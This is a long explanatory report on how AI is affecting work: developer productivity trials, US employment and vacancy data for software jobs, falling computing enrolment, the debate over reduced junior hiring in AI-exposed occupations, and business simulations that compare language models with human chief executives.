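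METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Either difference could be due to chance, and METR thinks both probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI.

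Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her two hours out of ten, or 20 per cent. If she keeps those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be zero.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own estimates, which the first trial showed to be poor. Asking only about speed can also overstate the benefit of AI. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers both how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. A researcher may use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of days, but if she would never have built it by hand, the gain in value is much smaller than the gain in speed.

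Even older tools raised developers' output in company trials. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which then suggested the next lines of code as they typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines the results for 4,867 developers and finds that those with access completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan.

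For recent tools, the most detailed evidence comes from a study of one company by He and colleagues. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of this rise was unrelated to when each developer adopted AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of co-workers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods give increases of only 14 and 18 per cent, and the 18 per cent increase could be due to chance, but these methods probably miss gains that build up with use.

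The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The heaviest users of AI tripled their output while light users did not increase theirs, perhaps partly because productive people find more uses for AI. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, about 7 per cent of an average US developer's pay.

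The gain was 44 per cent in repositories started since 2022 and 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This difference helps to explain the result of the first METR trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects.

The benefit of the newest models is less clear. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) or Fable 5 (June 2026), to help them make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

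Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, looked for a similar gain in ordinary work. In June 2026 a US export order cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users went back to a weaker model. Hua followed 297 of them on GitHub. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, a difference that could be due to chance. They opened no fewer pull requests without Fable 5.

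These measures are not very sensitive. Before Fable 5 came out, the group was already merging about 93 per cent of its pull requests within a week. In a sample that Hua checked, developers merged 95 per cent of their own changes, and 90 per cent of the changes had no approval from anyone else. Developers may also have given the better model harder tasks, which a count would not show. But both studies could be right, since writing code faster helps little if a developer spends most of her time deciding what to build and checking it.

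The 19 per cent slowdown no longer describes what AI does for most developers, and the Copilot trials tested software that is now several generations old. The finding about older code from He et al. is more recent, and developers' poor judgement of their own gains depends less on which model they use.

### Employment, pay and vacancies

The number of computer programmers in the United States fell by 18 per cent between 2022 and 2024, from about 147,000 to 121,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the same two years the number of software developers rose by 6 per cent, from 1.59 million to 1.69 million. Median pay in 2024 was about $99,000 for programmers and $133,000 for developers. Frey and Osborne had ranked programmers as more at risk from automation than developers, which matches these changes in employment, although AI may not have caused them. Programming jobs had been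 declining since the early 2000s, and some employers may have retitled programmers as developers.

More recent figures for developers are mostly good. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, reports that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly up, at about $148,000. SIEPR cites Federal Reserve research showing that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, but more slowly than before. An automated news brief, DoNews' *AI兴起推动美国高级软件开发岗增长15%* (2026), reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects developer jobs to grow by 10 per cent, or about 175,000, by 2035. A year earlier the bureau had projected 16 per cent growth for developers over ten years, and a 6 per cent fall for programmers.

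Whether vacancies for developers appear to have risen or fallen depends on the starting date. Advertisements for developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, so comparisons with that year show steep falls. Wilkins (2026) reports in *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* that advertisements for entry-level computing jobs in New York City have fallen by 49 per cent since 2022. But since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, Indeed's advertisements for developers have risen by nearly 15 per cent, while those for all jobs have fallen by 7 per cent. Senior positions made up 71 per cent of the growth in the year to May 2026. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) contrasts the same 15 per cent rise with a 20 per cent fall in employment among young developers, a gap that also appears in other office jobs.

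Unemployment across all US technology occupations was 2.8 per cent in July 2026, compared with 4.3 per cent for the whole workforce, according to CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026). Employment in those occupations fell by about 26,000 that month, but monthly figures vary too much to show a trend.

If every US employer had achieved He and colleagues' gain of 1.46 times, each piece of software would need 32 per cent less labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, the number of developers would then fall by 17 per cent under the demand formula. It has not fallen by anything close to that. Most companies have probably gained much less so far, or buyers want a lot more software when it gets cheaper. Both explanations are plausible, but only the second would protect developers' jobs as the tools spread.

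### Other reasons why hiring fell

AI is a poor explanation for the fall in hiring that began in 2022, because the AI tools available then could do little of a developer's work. Interest rates fit the timing better. The Federal Reserve began raising them sharply in March 2022, and SIEPR cites two papers which find that hiring in AI-exposed occupations started to fall after that but before ChatGPT came out in November. Many software companies spend borrowed or investors' money for years before they make a profit, so higher rates hurt them especially.

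Over-hiring during the pandemic could also explain the fall. It would be hard to say how much each cause contributed, since both affected the same companies in the same months.

A change in US tax law also took effect in 2022. Companies had been able to deduct developers' salaries immediately, but now had to spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen for developers abroad. A company that earned $1 million and spent all of it on US developers could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed 21 per cent tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000, despite having made no profit. This probably hurt small companies most. Congress restored the immediate deduction for US salaries in July 2025, but vacancies had already started to recover by then, so the tax change cannot be the only cause of the fall in vacancies.

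Offshoring is harder to judge, because US figures do not include jobs that companies create in India or Poland instead. US vacancies stopped falling after February 2025, which suggests that companies were not mainly moving development abroad, though they may have moved some of the simpler work.

AI may still have had an effect since 2024, when the tools became much more capable. But vacancies began to rise when coding agents arrived, which is when they should have fallen fastest if AI were replacing developers in general. There is a stronger case that AI has affected who gets hired, because interest rates and taxes raise the cost of both senior and junior developers and so do not easily explain a difference in hiring between them.

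### The fall in computing enrolment

Students have reacted anyway. In fall 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 per cent at four-year US colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Overall undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 per cent.

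The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) attributes this year's enrollment changes to the cost of college, new limits on federal loans for graduate students, and uncertainty about AI in technology fields. Cost alone can't explain why undergraduates left computing while health courses at four-year colleges grew by 6.2 per cent. Predictions about AI are a likely reason, but students can also see how recent graduates have fared. Hollingsworth and Forster's *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) puts unemployment among recent computing graduates at about 7.1 per cent and reports that philosophy and art history graduates are more likely to have a job.

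The number of new students may have fallen by much more than 12 per cent. If all four year groups had been the same size and only the newest had shrunk, it would have had to lose about half its students to cut total enrolment by 12 per cent. The actual fall in new students is probably smaller than that, because enrolment was already declining in earlier years and some older students will have changed subject.

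A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030, but she has to choose her subject based on what she knows now. This delay can turn a surplus of graduates into a shortage. Suppose employers need 100 new graduates a year and colleges produce 120. Twenty cannot find jobs in their field, which discourages other students, and the next intake is only 80. Four years later employers are 20 short, so they raise pay, which attracts too many students again. Economists call this a cobweb cycle. Computing may already have been through half of one, since Hollingsworth and Forster attribute graduates' high unemployment partly to the huge numbers who enrolled during the coding boom.

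A shortage in 2030 is far from certain. By then, AI may do so much of the work that 80 graduates are enough, and the students who chose nursing will have been right. Employers can also recruit developers from other fields more easily than hospitals can find extra radiologists, because writing software requires no licence and AI makes it easier to learn. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers had the largest percentage gain in output, and they may have written little code before.

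Experienced developers would be much harder to replace at short notice. Employers are now most eager to hire them, and if that demand lasts, the small classes of 2026 will still be causing shortages in the late 2030s, when those students would have had several years of experience.

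## Entry-level office workers

Job prospects have worsened for young developers but not for their older colleagues, and economists have found the same pattern in many other kinds of office work. In May 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Nothing on that scale had happened by mid-2026, but companies were hiring noticeably fewer people in their early twenties for work AI can do. Economists still disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

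### Amodei's forecast

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei expected the job losses, along with unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent, within one to five years. The forecast covered technology, finance, law, consulting and other office work. Axios also reported that he and others expected companies to stop creating jobs, then stop filling vacancies, and finally replace their existing workers.

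That puts the deadline between May 2026 and May 2030. US unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). The forecast is undecided until 2030, but so far unemployment hasn't moved towards 10 per cent.

Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", and in May he suggested that people's remaining tasks would expand to fill their time. In June he wrote that large and lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology. His proposed remedies include tax breaks for companies that keep staff and insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, according to ifeng's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026).

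In September Anthropic published scenarios for three levels of disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) has a smaller fraction in its title than Amodei's half of entry-level jobs, but that fraction covers workers at every level. If entry-level jobs make up less than 40 per cent of white-collar work, it would mean more lost jobs than his forecast.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He pointed out that people do not use Claude for all the tasks of any occupation in O\*NET. Although Claude may be able to do more than people use it for, this usage suggests that AI has taken over many entry-level tasks but few whole jobs.

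### How the payroll study arrives at 19 per cent

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US firms with more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to track employment by age and occupation, and in August 2026 they extended the study to June 2026. Their main sample is a *balanced panel* of firms present in every month since January 2021, and it includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

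The researchers ranked occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou's group and divided them into quintiles, each with a fifth of the occupations rather than a fifth of the workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, 38 per cent of the workers were in the most exposed quintile in November 2022 and 6 per cent were in the least exposed.

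From then, when ChatGPT came out, until June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed quintiles. It rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the less exposed ones had 110. The relative employment gap is therefore

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19,

or 19 per cent. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. If employment there had stayed level, the gap would be 11 per cent.

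The two exposed quintiles held 57 per cent of this age group's jobs in 2022, so total employment at these ages fell by only about 2 per cent (0.57 × 0.89 + 0.43 × 1.10 ≈ 0.98). Some people who would once have become junior analysts probably took less exposed jobs instead, and the gap between the groups counts them twice, as a loss in one and a gain in the other. If these moves explained the whole gap, employment in both groups would otherwise have fallen by about 2 per cent, and the exposed occupations would be 9 per cent short of young workers rather than 19.

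Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 per cent in the two quintiles of occupations most exposed to AI. Across all ages, employment rose by 4 per cent in the most exposed quintile and 6 per cent in the whole sample, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread displacement.

Even the decline among young workers is much slower than Amodei's forecast requires. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations has fallen by about 3 per cent a year. To reach half its 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 14 per cent a year from now on. This age group is only a rough stand-in for entry-level jobs, but a better measure is unlikely to make up so large a difference.

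### Fewer hires, similar pay growth

The exposed occupations lost young workers because companies hired fewer of them. Young people in these occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and this likelihood fell at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. This fits the first steps Axios described, in which companies stop creating jobs and stop filling vacancies.

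Pay has not diverged in the same way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries had followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations at every age, and that changes in young recruits' starting pay had no clear link with exposure. Lower demand for juniors would be expected to reduce their pay, but employers may be reluctant to cut salaries, or AI may have removed both easy and expert tasks. In Autor and Thompson's theory, removing easy tasks and removing expert tasks push pay in opposite directions. The data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

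How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task (automating use) or works on it with the AI (complementary use). Where automating use was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference shrank with age and almost disappeared for workers over 50. Complementary use was not linked to lower employment, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was linked to slightly faster growth.

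This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously hurt young people most in the occupations where users delegate work to a chatbot. But the usage data cover only one company's product, and Claude itself did the sorting.

### Why AI might hurt beginners most

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces *codified* knowledge, which people can write down and teach, and complements *tacit* knowledge, which they acquire through practice. A new law graduate knows the rules of contract law and can summarise an agreement. A partner also knows from experience which clause the other side will probably give up. A chatbot can write the summary in place of the graduate, while helping the partner handle more cases.

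The payroll data partly fit this theory. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the result for codified knowledge disappears once the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may reflect something else about jobs that require a degree.

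In customer service, AI raised beginners' output the most, which can by itself reduce the number of beginners an employer needs. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) models this effect together with two others: juniors lose some tasks to AI and may take over some from seniors. Suppose a firm needs 100 hours of junior work a week. If AI takes over 30 of those hours and lets juniors do the rest in 20 per cent less time, the firm needs only 56 hours. If it also gives juniors 14 hours of tasks that seniors used to do, it needs 70.

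Hosseini and Lichtinger examined how the tasks listed in job advertisements changed. At firms that adopted AI, tasks exposed to AI became less common in advertisements for junior jobs after 2023. Tasks that seniors typically do did not noticeably move into junior jobs, so juniors seem to have lost some tasks without gaining many new ones.

### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

The payroll study compares occupations and does not show which firms use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms instead, using LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters made up under 4 per cent of the firms but had about 16 per cent of the jobs.

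Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Within the next six quarters, it fell about 9 per cent at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. Slower hiring again explains most of the fall. Fewer juniors left, and promotions rose slightly.

Adopters tend to be larger than other firms and may differ from them in other ways that affect the result. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also compared juniors and seniors within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that influences all of a firm's staff equally, and again found a fall of about 9 per cent. They also tracked junior employment before and after each firm's first integrator advertisement. It showed no unusual trend in the two years before the advertisement, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8 per cent lower after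 two years.

There is still reason to doubt that AI caused the overall decline, which began in early 2023, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do soon. They cannot test this directly, and if companies expected too much, the cut may be temporary.

The effect is also small for the economy as a whole. If adopters have the same share of junior jobs as of all jobs, a 9 per cent fall at these firms equals about 1.4 per cent of junior employment, and other firms may have hired some of the people the adopters turned away. But many companies use AI without advertising for an integrator, and counting them as non-adopters probably makes the measured effect too small.

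### Earlier trends, education and the national surveys

The gap in the payroll data followed a pandemic boom, when young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. This relative employment then fell by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the boom and were complete by November 2022. A return to normal should have stopped there, but the decline continued for another 17 points.

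Their reply rules out a simple rebound, but not a longer trend. The relative position of exposed occupations fell by roughly five points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release. AI could have caused the later part of the decline, but only if it took over at about the time the earlier causes faded and produced a fall of about the same speed, which would be a coincidence that needs explaining.

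Education is a more serious problem. The table shows the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the quintiles of occupations most and least exposed to AI, after accounting for other features of each occupation.

| What the comparison accounts for | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
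| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes at least half of the difference, and in the sample that starts in 2021 the remainder could easily be due to chance. So the market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may replace what people learn at college, in which case this comparison removes part of AI's real effect. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which seems reasonable. They also find a difference among occupations in which few workers have degrees.

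For the youngest workers, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles from 2022 to 2024 is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large, nationally representative Census Bureau survey.

| Sector | ADP payrolls | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

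The survey's overall figure could be due to chance. But the two sources' figures match closely for the sectors that employ most of the people Amodei had in mind, and differ mostly for schools, hospitals and government. Part of the difference may come from the Census Bureau's recent changes to how it weights survey answers.

ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms, and the balanced panel excludes firms founded after it begins. Young people who would once have joined a bank may now work for a start-up that these data leave out. The 19 per cent figure therefore applies to established, mostly larger employers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against extending it to the whole economy.

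### Interest rates and timing

Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet, made the best-known case against AI as the main cause in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026). They found that job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve had just started raising interest rates, and by summer 2023 it had raised them by more than five percentage points (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the dates are easy to check.

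Almost half of the decline in employment for young software engineers and customer service workers in the original payroll study had happened by June 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet find it implausible that companies had already reorganised their work around a new and unreliable chatbot by then. OpenAI did not release a version of ChatGPT with privacy and security assurances for companies until that August, and at the end of 2023 fewer than 10 per cent of large US businesses planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

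They also argue that looking only at workers aged 22 to 25 exaggerates any fall in hiring. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 stops hiring for a year and dismisses nobody, it ends the year with no 22-year-olds, and its 25-year-olds have turned 26. The 22 to 25 group has lost a quarter of its members, although the employer treated all ages alike. In line with this, advertisements for junior and senior jobs in the most exposed occupations fell in parallel after spring 2022, and the decline in junior ones levelled off sooner.

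Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen answered in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Using other economists' estimates of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, they found that the most AI-exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but is hardly exposed to AI. Accounting for this sensitivity barely changes the gap (see the table of comparisons). But the estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software and finance companies.

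When they accounted for changes that affected all of a firm's staff, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they concede that other factors caused at least part of the earlier fall. The gap on this measure had reached 16 per cent by October 2025, but these estimates became more sensitive to the choice of method after they improved their data in 2026.

They answer the ageing argument by pointing out that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where starting ages differ less between exposed and unexposed occupations. They also stress that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that whatever is happening is not going away.

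The widening gap is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose hiring fell by 20 per cent in spring 2022 and stayed at the lower level, and that everyone starts work at 22. The group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by about 5 per cent of its original size each year, as each smaller intake replaced a full one, and would stop shrinking in spring 2026. The 2022 drop could therefore explain a gap that was still growing in 2025, but only if hiring stayed low after interest rates came down, which would not be expected if interest rates had caused the drop. If the gap continues to grow in 2027, a single drop in hiring in 2022 will no longer be a credible explanation.

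Remote work is another possible explanation for weak junior hiring, since new recruits may learn less when their colleagues are at home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring mostly disappeared once they accounted for working from home. In the ADP data, most of the link remains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a link when they tried to reproduce Lambert and Schindler's method, so the difference in results probably comes from the data.

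### A decline that goes back to 2012

The economist Li Gan looked further back in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026). He distinguishes producing a first version of something, such as a report or a calculation, from judging whether it is right. He had a language model rate all 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET on a scale between the two, and its ratings of a random sample agreed well with the average of four people's ratings.

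Since 2012, employment has grown more slowly in office occupations that involve more execution, and Gan found no change in this pattern after 2022. Where execution made up ten percentage points more of an occupation's work, employment grew about 1.4 per cent a year more slowly in 2016–2019, 1 per cent in 2019–2022 and 1.4 per cent in 2022–2025. So companies were already moving away from the kind of work that juniors mostly do before 2022. But his method could detect only a large change, and most of the pattern comes from differences between broad fields such as office support and management.

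The same study also found slower growth in occupations more exposed to AI. This was already true before 2022, but the link was clearly stronger in 2022–2025 than during the pandemic. It was also stronger than in 2016–2019, though that difference could be due to chance. Gan does not attribute the change to AI.

Gan also tested whether workers aged 22 to 30 in exposed or execution-heavy occupations had become less likely to be employed than those aged 35 to 64, and found that they had not. This counts against large-scale dismissals of young workers, but it barely tests the claim about hiring. His data cover people in the labour force and assign them to occupations, so they miss a graduate who wanted to become an analyst but never entered the occupation. Companies could therefore be hiring far fewer young people as analysts even though Gan found no effect on young people's employment.

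### Evidence from other countries and from unemployment

Some of the strongest evidence against an AI effect comes from Denmark. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect of AI on earnings or hours in detailed Danish data, with estimates precise enough to rule out all but small effects. Workplaces that adopted AI did not create or destroy jobs at a different rate from other workplaces. Employment of early-career workers did fall in Denmark, but not because of AI. The Danish study dates from 2025, so it cannot cover the year in which the US gap grew from 15 to 19 per cent.

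France looks more like the United States. The statistics office INSEE (2026) found that employment in computer programming had turned down over two years in both countries while the value of the industry's output grew, and said this was likely to affect young people entering the labour market. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) is more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), it describes an apparent slowdown in young people's employment but says that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect, partly because companies still make only modest use of it. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

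Employment in Canada grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations at every level of exposure to AI, but it grew more slowly for people under 30, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. Growth was also slower for people without a bachelor's degree, whose work tends to be less exposed, so a generally weak job market may partly explain the slower growth among young people. Statistics Canada's researchers warn that AI's effect is hard to separate from other trends.

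In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory published a measure of exposure that combines what AI can do with what people use Claude for. In a July update, McCrory found that US unemployment among workers in the occupations where people use Claude most to automate tasks had not risen relative to unemployment among less exposed workers. However, he found that hiring of young people in exposed roles had weakened over the past year.

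These two findings are compatible. Unemployment by occupation mostly counts people who have lost a job in that occupation, and a graduate who settles for work in a shop is not counted as unemployed. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* is much less reassuring. It links 45 per cent of the fall in young people's employment rate, and a third of the rise in their unemployment, to changes in job demand associated with AI. It finds these effects mainly among people entering the labour market.

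Most studies that measure hiring find that it has weakened for young people in work exposed to AI, while most that measure total employment or unemployment find little weakening. AI has probably contributed to the weaker hiring since 2024. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom better explain the weakness before then. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that no single study can settle the matter.

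### Where senior staff would come from

Today's juniors are the only people who can become experienced staff in ten years. A company that stops hiring them saves wages now and can recruit seniors from competitors later, but only if those competitors have kept hiring juniors. Each company also has a reason to let others pay for training, because a junior may leave once she becomes useful.

Gan sets out how long a shortage would take to appear. Each year a share δ of senior staff leave, and a share μ of the juniors hired L years earlier join them. If S is the number of seniors and N the number of juniors hired in a year, then

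S(next year) = (1 − δ) × S + μ × N(L years ago).

Suppose a profession has 1,000 seniors, of whom 3.3 per cent leave each year, and hires 100 juniors a year, of whom 33 per cent become senior after ten years. Each year, 33 promotions replace the 33 departures. If hiring then falls permanently by 19 per cent, the number of seniors stays at 1,000 for ten years. It then declines towards 810, taking another 21 years to get halfway there. Employers would have little warning, and even if they returned to normal hiring when the shortage appeared, they would wait another ten years for the first extra seniors.

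The seniors who remained might also be less skilled. In Gan's model, people learn to judge work by doing it, as when an auditor learns to spot a suspicious figure by preparing accounts. If AI prepares the accounts, new seniors will have had less practice. AI may also increase the amount of work that needs checking. Suppose a firm produces 100 reports. Software can check a fifth of them and staff have time to check another 40, so 60 per cent are checked. If AI doubles the number of reports to 200, software can check 40 but the same staff can still check only 40, so the share falls to 40 per cent.

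No one has observed any of this yet, because the juniors whom companies did not hire in 2023 would have become senior only in the 2030s. By then AI may do much of the checking, so companies may need fewer seniors. AI could also speed up training, as it did for novices in customer service. And if companies have cut hiring because they expect too much of AI, they may reverse the cut. In the example, five years of reduced hiring followed by a full recovery would leave the profession about 30 seniors (3 per cent) short, which most employers could manage. A permanent cut of the size Amodei predicted would eventually halve the number of seniors.

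## Managers and chief executives

The executives who decide how many juniors to hire have sometimes predicted that AI will take their own jobs too. AI now does much of the analysis they used to ask their staff for, and it has run a few small shops, mostly at a loss. Companies have been cutting layers of managers for several years, though little of that has been because of AI so far.

AI's record is very uneven across seven functions of a chief executive: gathering information, forecasting, allocating money, setting goals, negotiating, motivating people and being accountable. A decision about closing a furniture factory can involve all seven. The head of the company has to find out which sites lose money, forecast next year's orders and decide where to spend the savings. The decision depends on whether the company wants growth or steady dividends, so she and the board need to have set a goal.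 If she goes ahead, she has to negotiate with the landlord and persuade good staff at the other sites to stay. Afterwards she answers to the board, and possibly to a court, for the result.

### Information and forecasts

Executives already use AI to gather information. BCG's *AI for CEOs* (2026) reviewed public statements by 15 well-known chief executives about their own use of AI. They mostly describe using it to learn about new subjects quickly, prepare for important conversations, summarise complicated material and test their own arguments. These statements show that the executives find AI useful, but not how good its answers are. BCG also sells advice on using AI. AI has to work from what people have written down, but a good executive also learns a lot from what people will only tell her in person.

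AI's business forecasts are harder to judge, because the outcome may take years to appear. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) used data from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and found that language models wrote and judged strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.52 between a model's ratings of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists, which means the model's ratings account for about 27 per cent of the variation in the investors' ratings. Investors often back companies that fail, so agreement with them does not show that a model's forecasts are right.

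### The simulated car company

The best-known comparison between AI and human chief executives appeared in the Harvard Business Review in 2024. It was written by Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir, Shahzad Ansari and Amal Zahra (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New research*, 2024). They recruited 344 people, who were either students at Central and South Asian universities or senior executives at a South Asian bank. Each ran a car company in a simulated US market, with each round representing a year. Players tried to make the company as valuable as possible without being fired by a simulated board, which had its own performance targets. OpenAI's GPT-4o then played the same game.

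The article's text, reposted in The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs?* (2024), shows that the researchers compared GPT-4o with only four of the 344 people: the two best students and two executives. GPT-4o outperformed them on nearly every measure, including profit and market share, but the board dismissed it sooner than the students.

The game included sudden shocks, such as the collapse in demand during the Covid pandemic. The students had prepared for trouble by avoiding rigid contracts, keeping stocks low and growing cautiously. GPT-4o kept pursuing growth and profit after its early successes until a shock ended the run. According to Entrepreneur, Mudassir told Business Insider that GPT-4o was not very good at handling abrupt changes. Early dismissal can cancel out a strong start. For example, a manager who earns $120 million a year but is dismissed after five years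 makes $600 million, less than the $800 million made by one who earns $100 million a year for eight years.

The two executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o and lost their jobs sooner than the students did, so the experiment is poor evidence that experienced people have foresight that AI lacks. It is also poor evidence about executives in general, since it included only two, both from banking. Mudassir's start-up made the game and develops similar simulations for companies, so he has a stake in the topic.

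### Newer models in newer simulations

The closest repeat with a human comparison is *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), by Allen and McDonald. They compared 34 language models with 249 MBA students at a leading US university, using a teaching game. The player runs a battery company for eight years and divides its research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80 per cent of revenue at the start, and a new one. Allen and McDonald changed all the names in the game so that a model could not simply recall a published solution.

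Several models from early 2025 beat the students' average, and OpenAI's small o3-mini came first. More advanced models from later that year, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than both the earlier models and the students. The later models made good profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new one. They were too cautious, whereas GPT-4o had taken too many risks in the car game. So a general claim that AI is reckless or timid in business would be out of date within about a year.

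The result depends partly on how success is measured. Allen and McDonald scaled total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best, then averaged the three. A company with 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology scores 0.43, and one with 0.6 for each scores 0.6. An owner who wanted dividends might well prefer the first. The models were not told which goal to pursue, whereas the students were taking a course that covered disruptive technology and had reason to expect the new battery to matter. When the researchers told the models to focus on the new technology, the advanced ones improved only slightly, and o3-mini focused on it too heavily and was fired.

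*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) also found excessive caution when it tested five models on reallocating a company's resources after conflicting advice from four advisers. The models nearly always produced a workable plan, but the more seriously a model engaged with the advice, the more moderate its decision became, even when a sharp change was needed.

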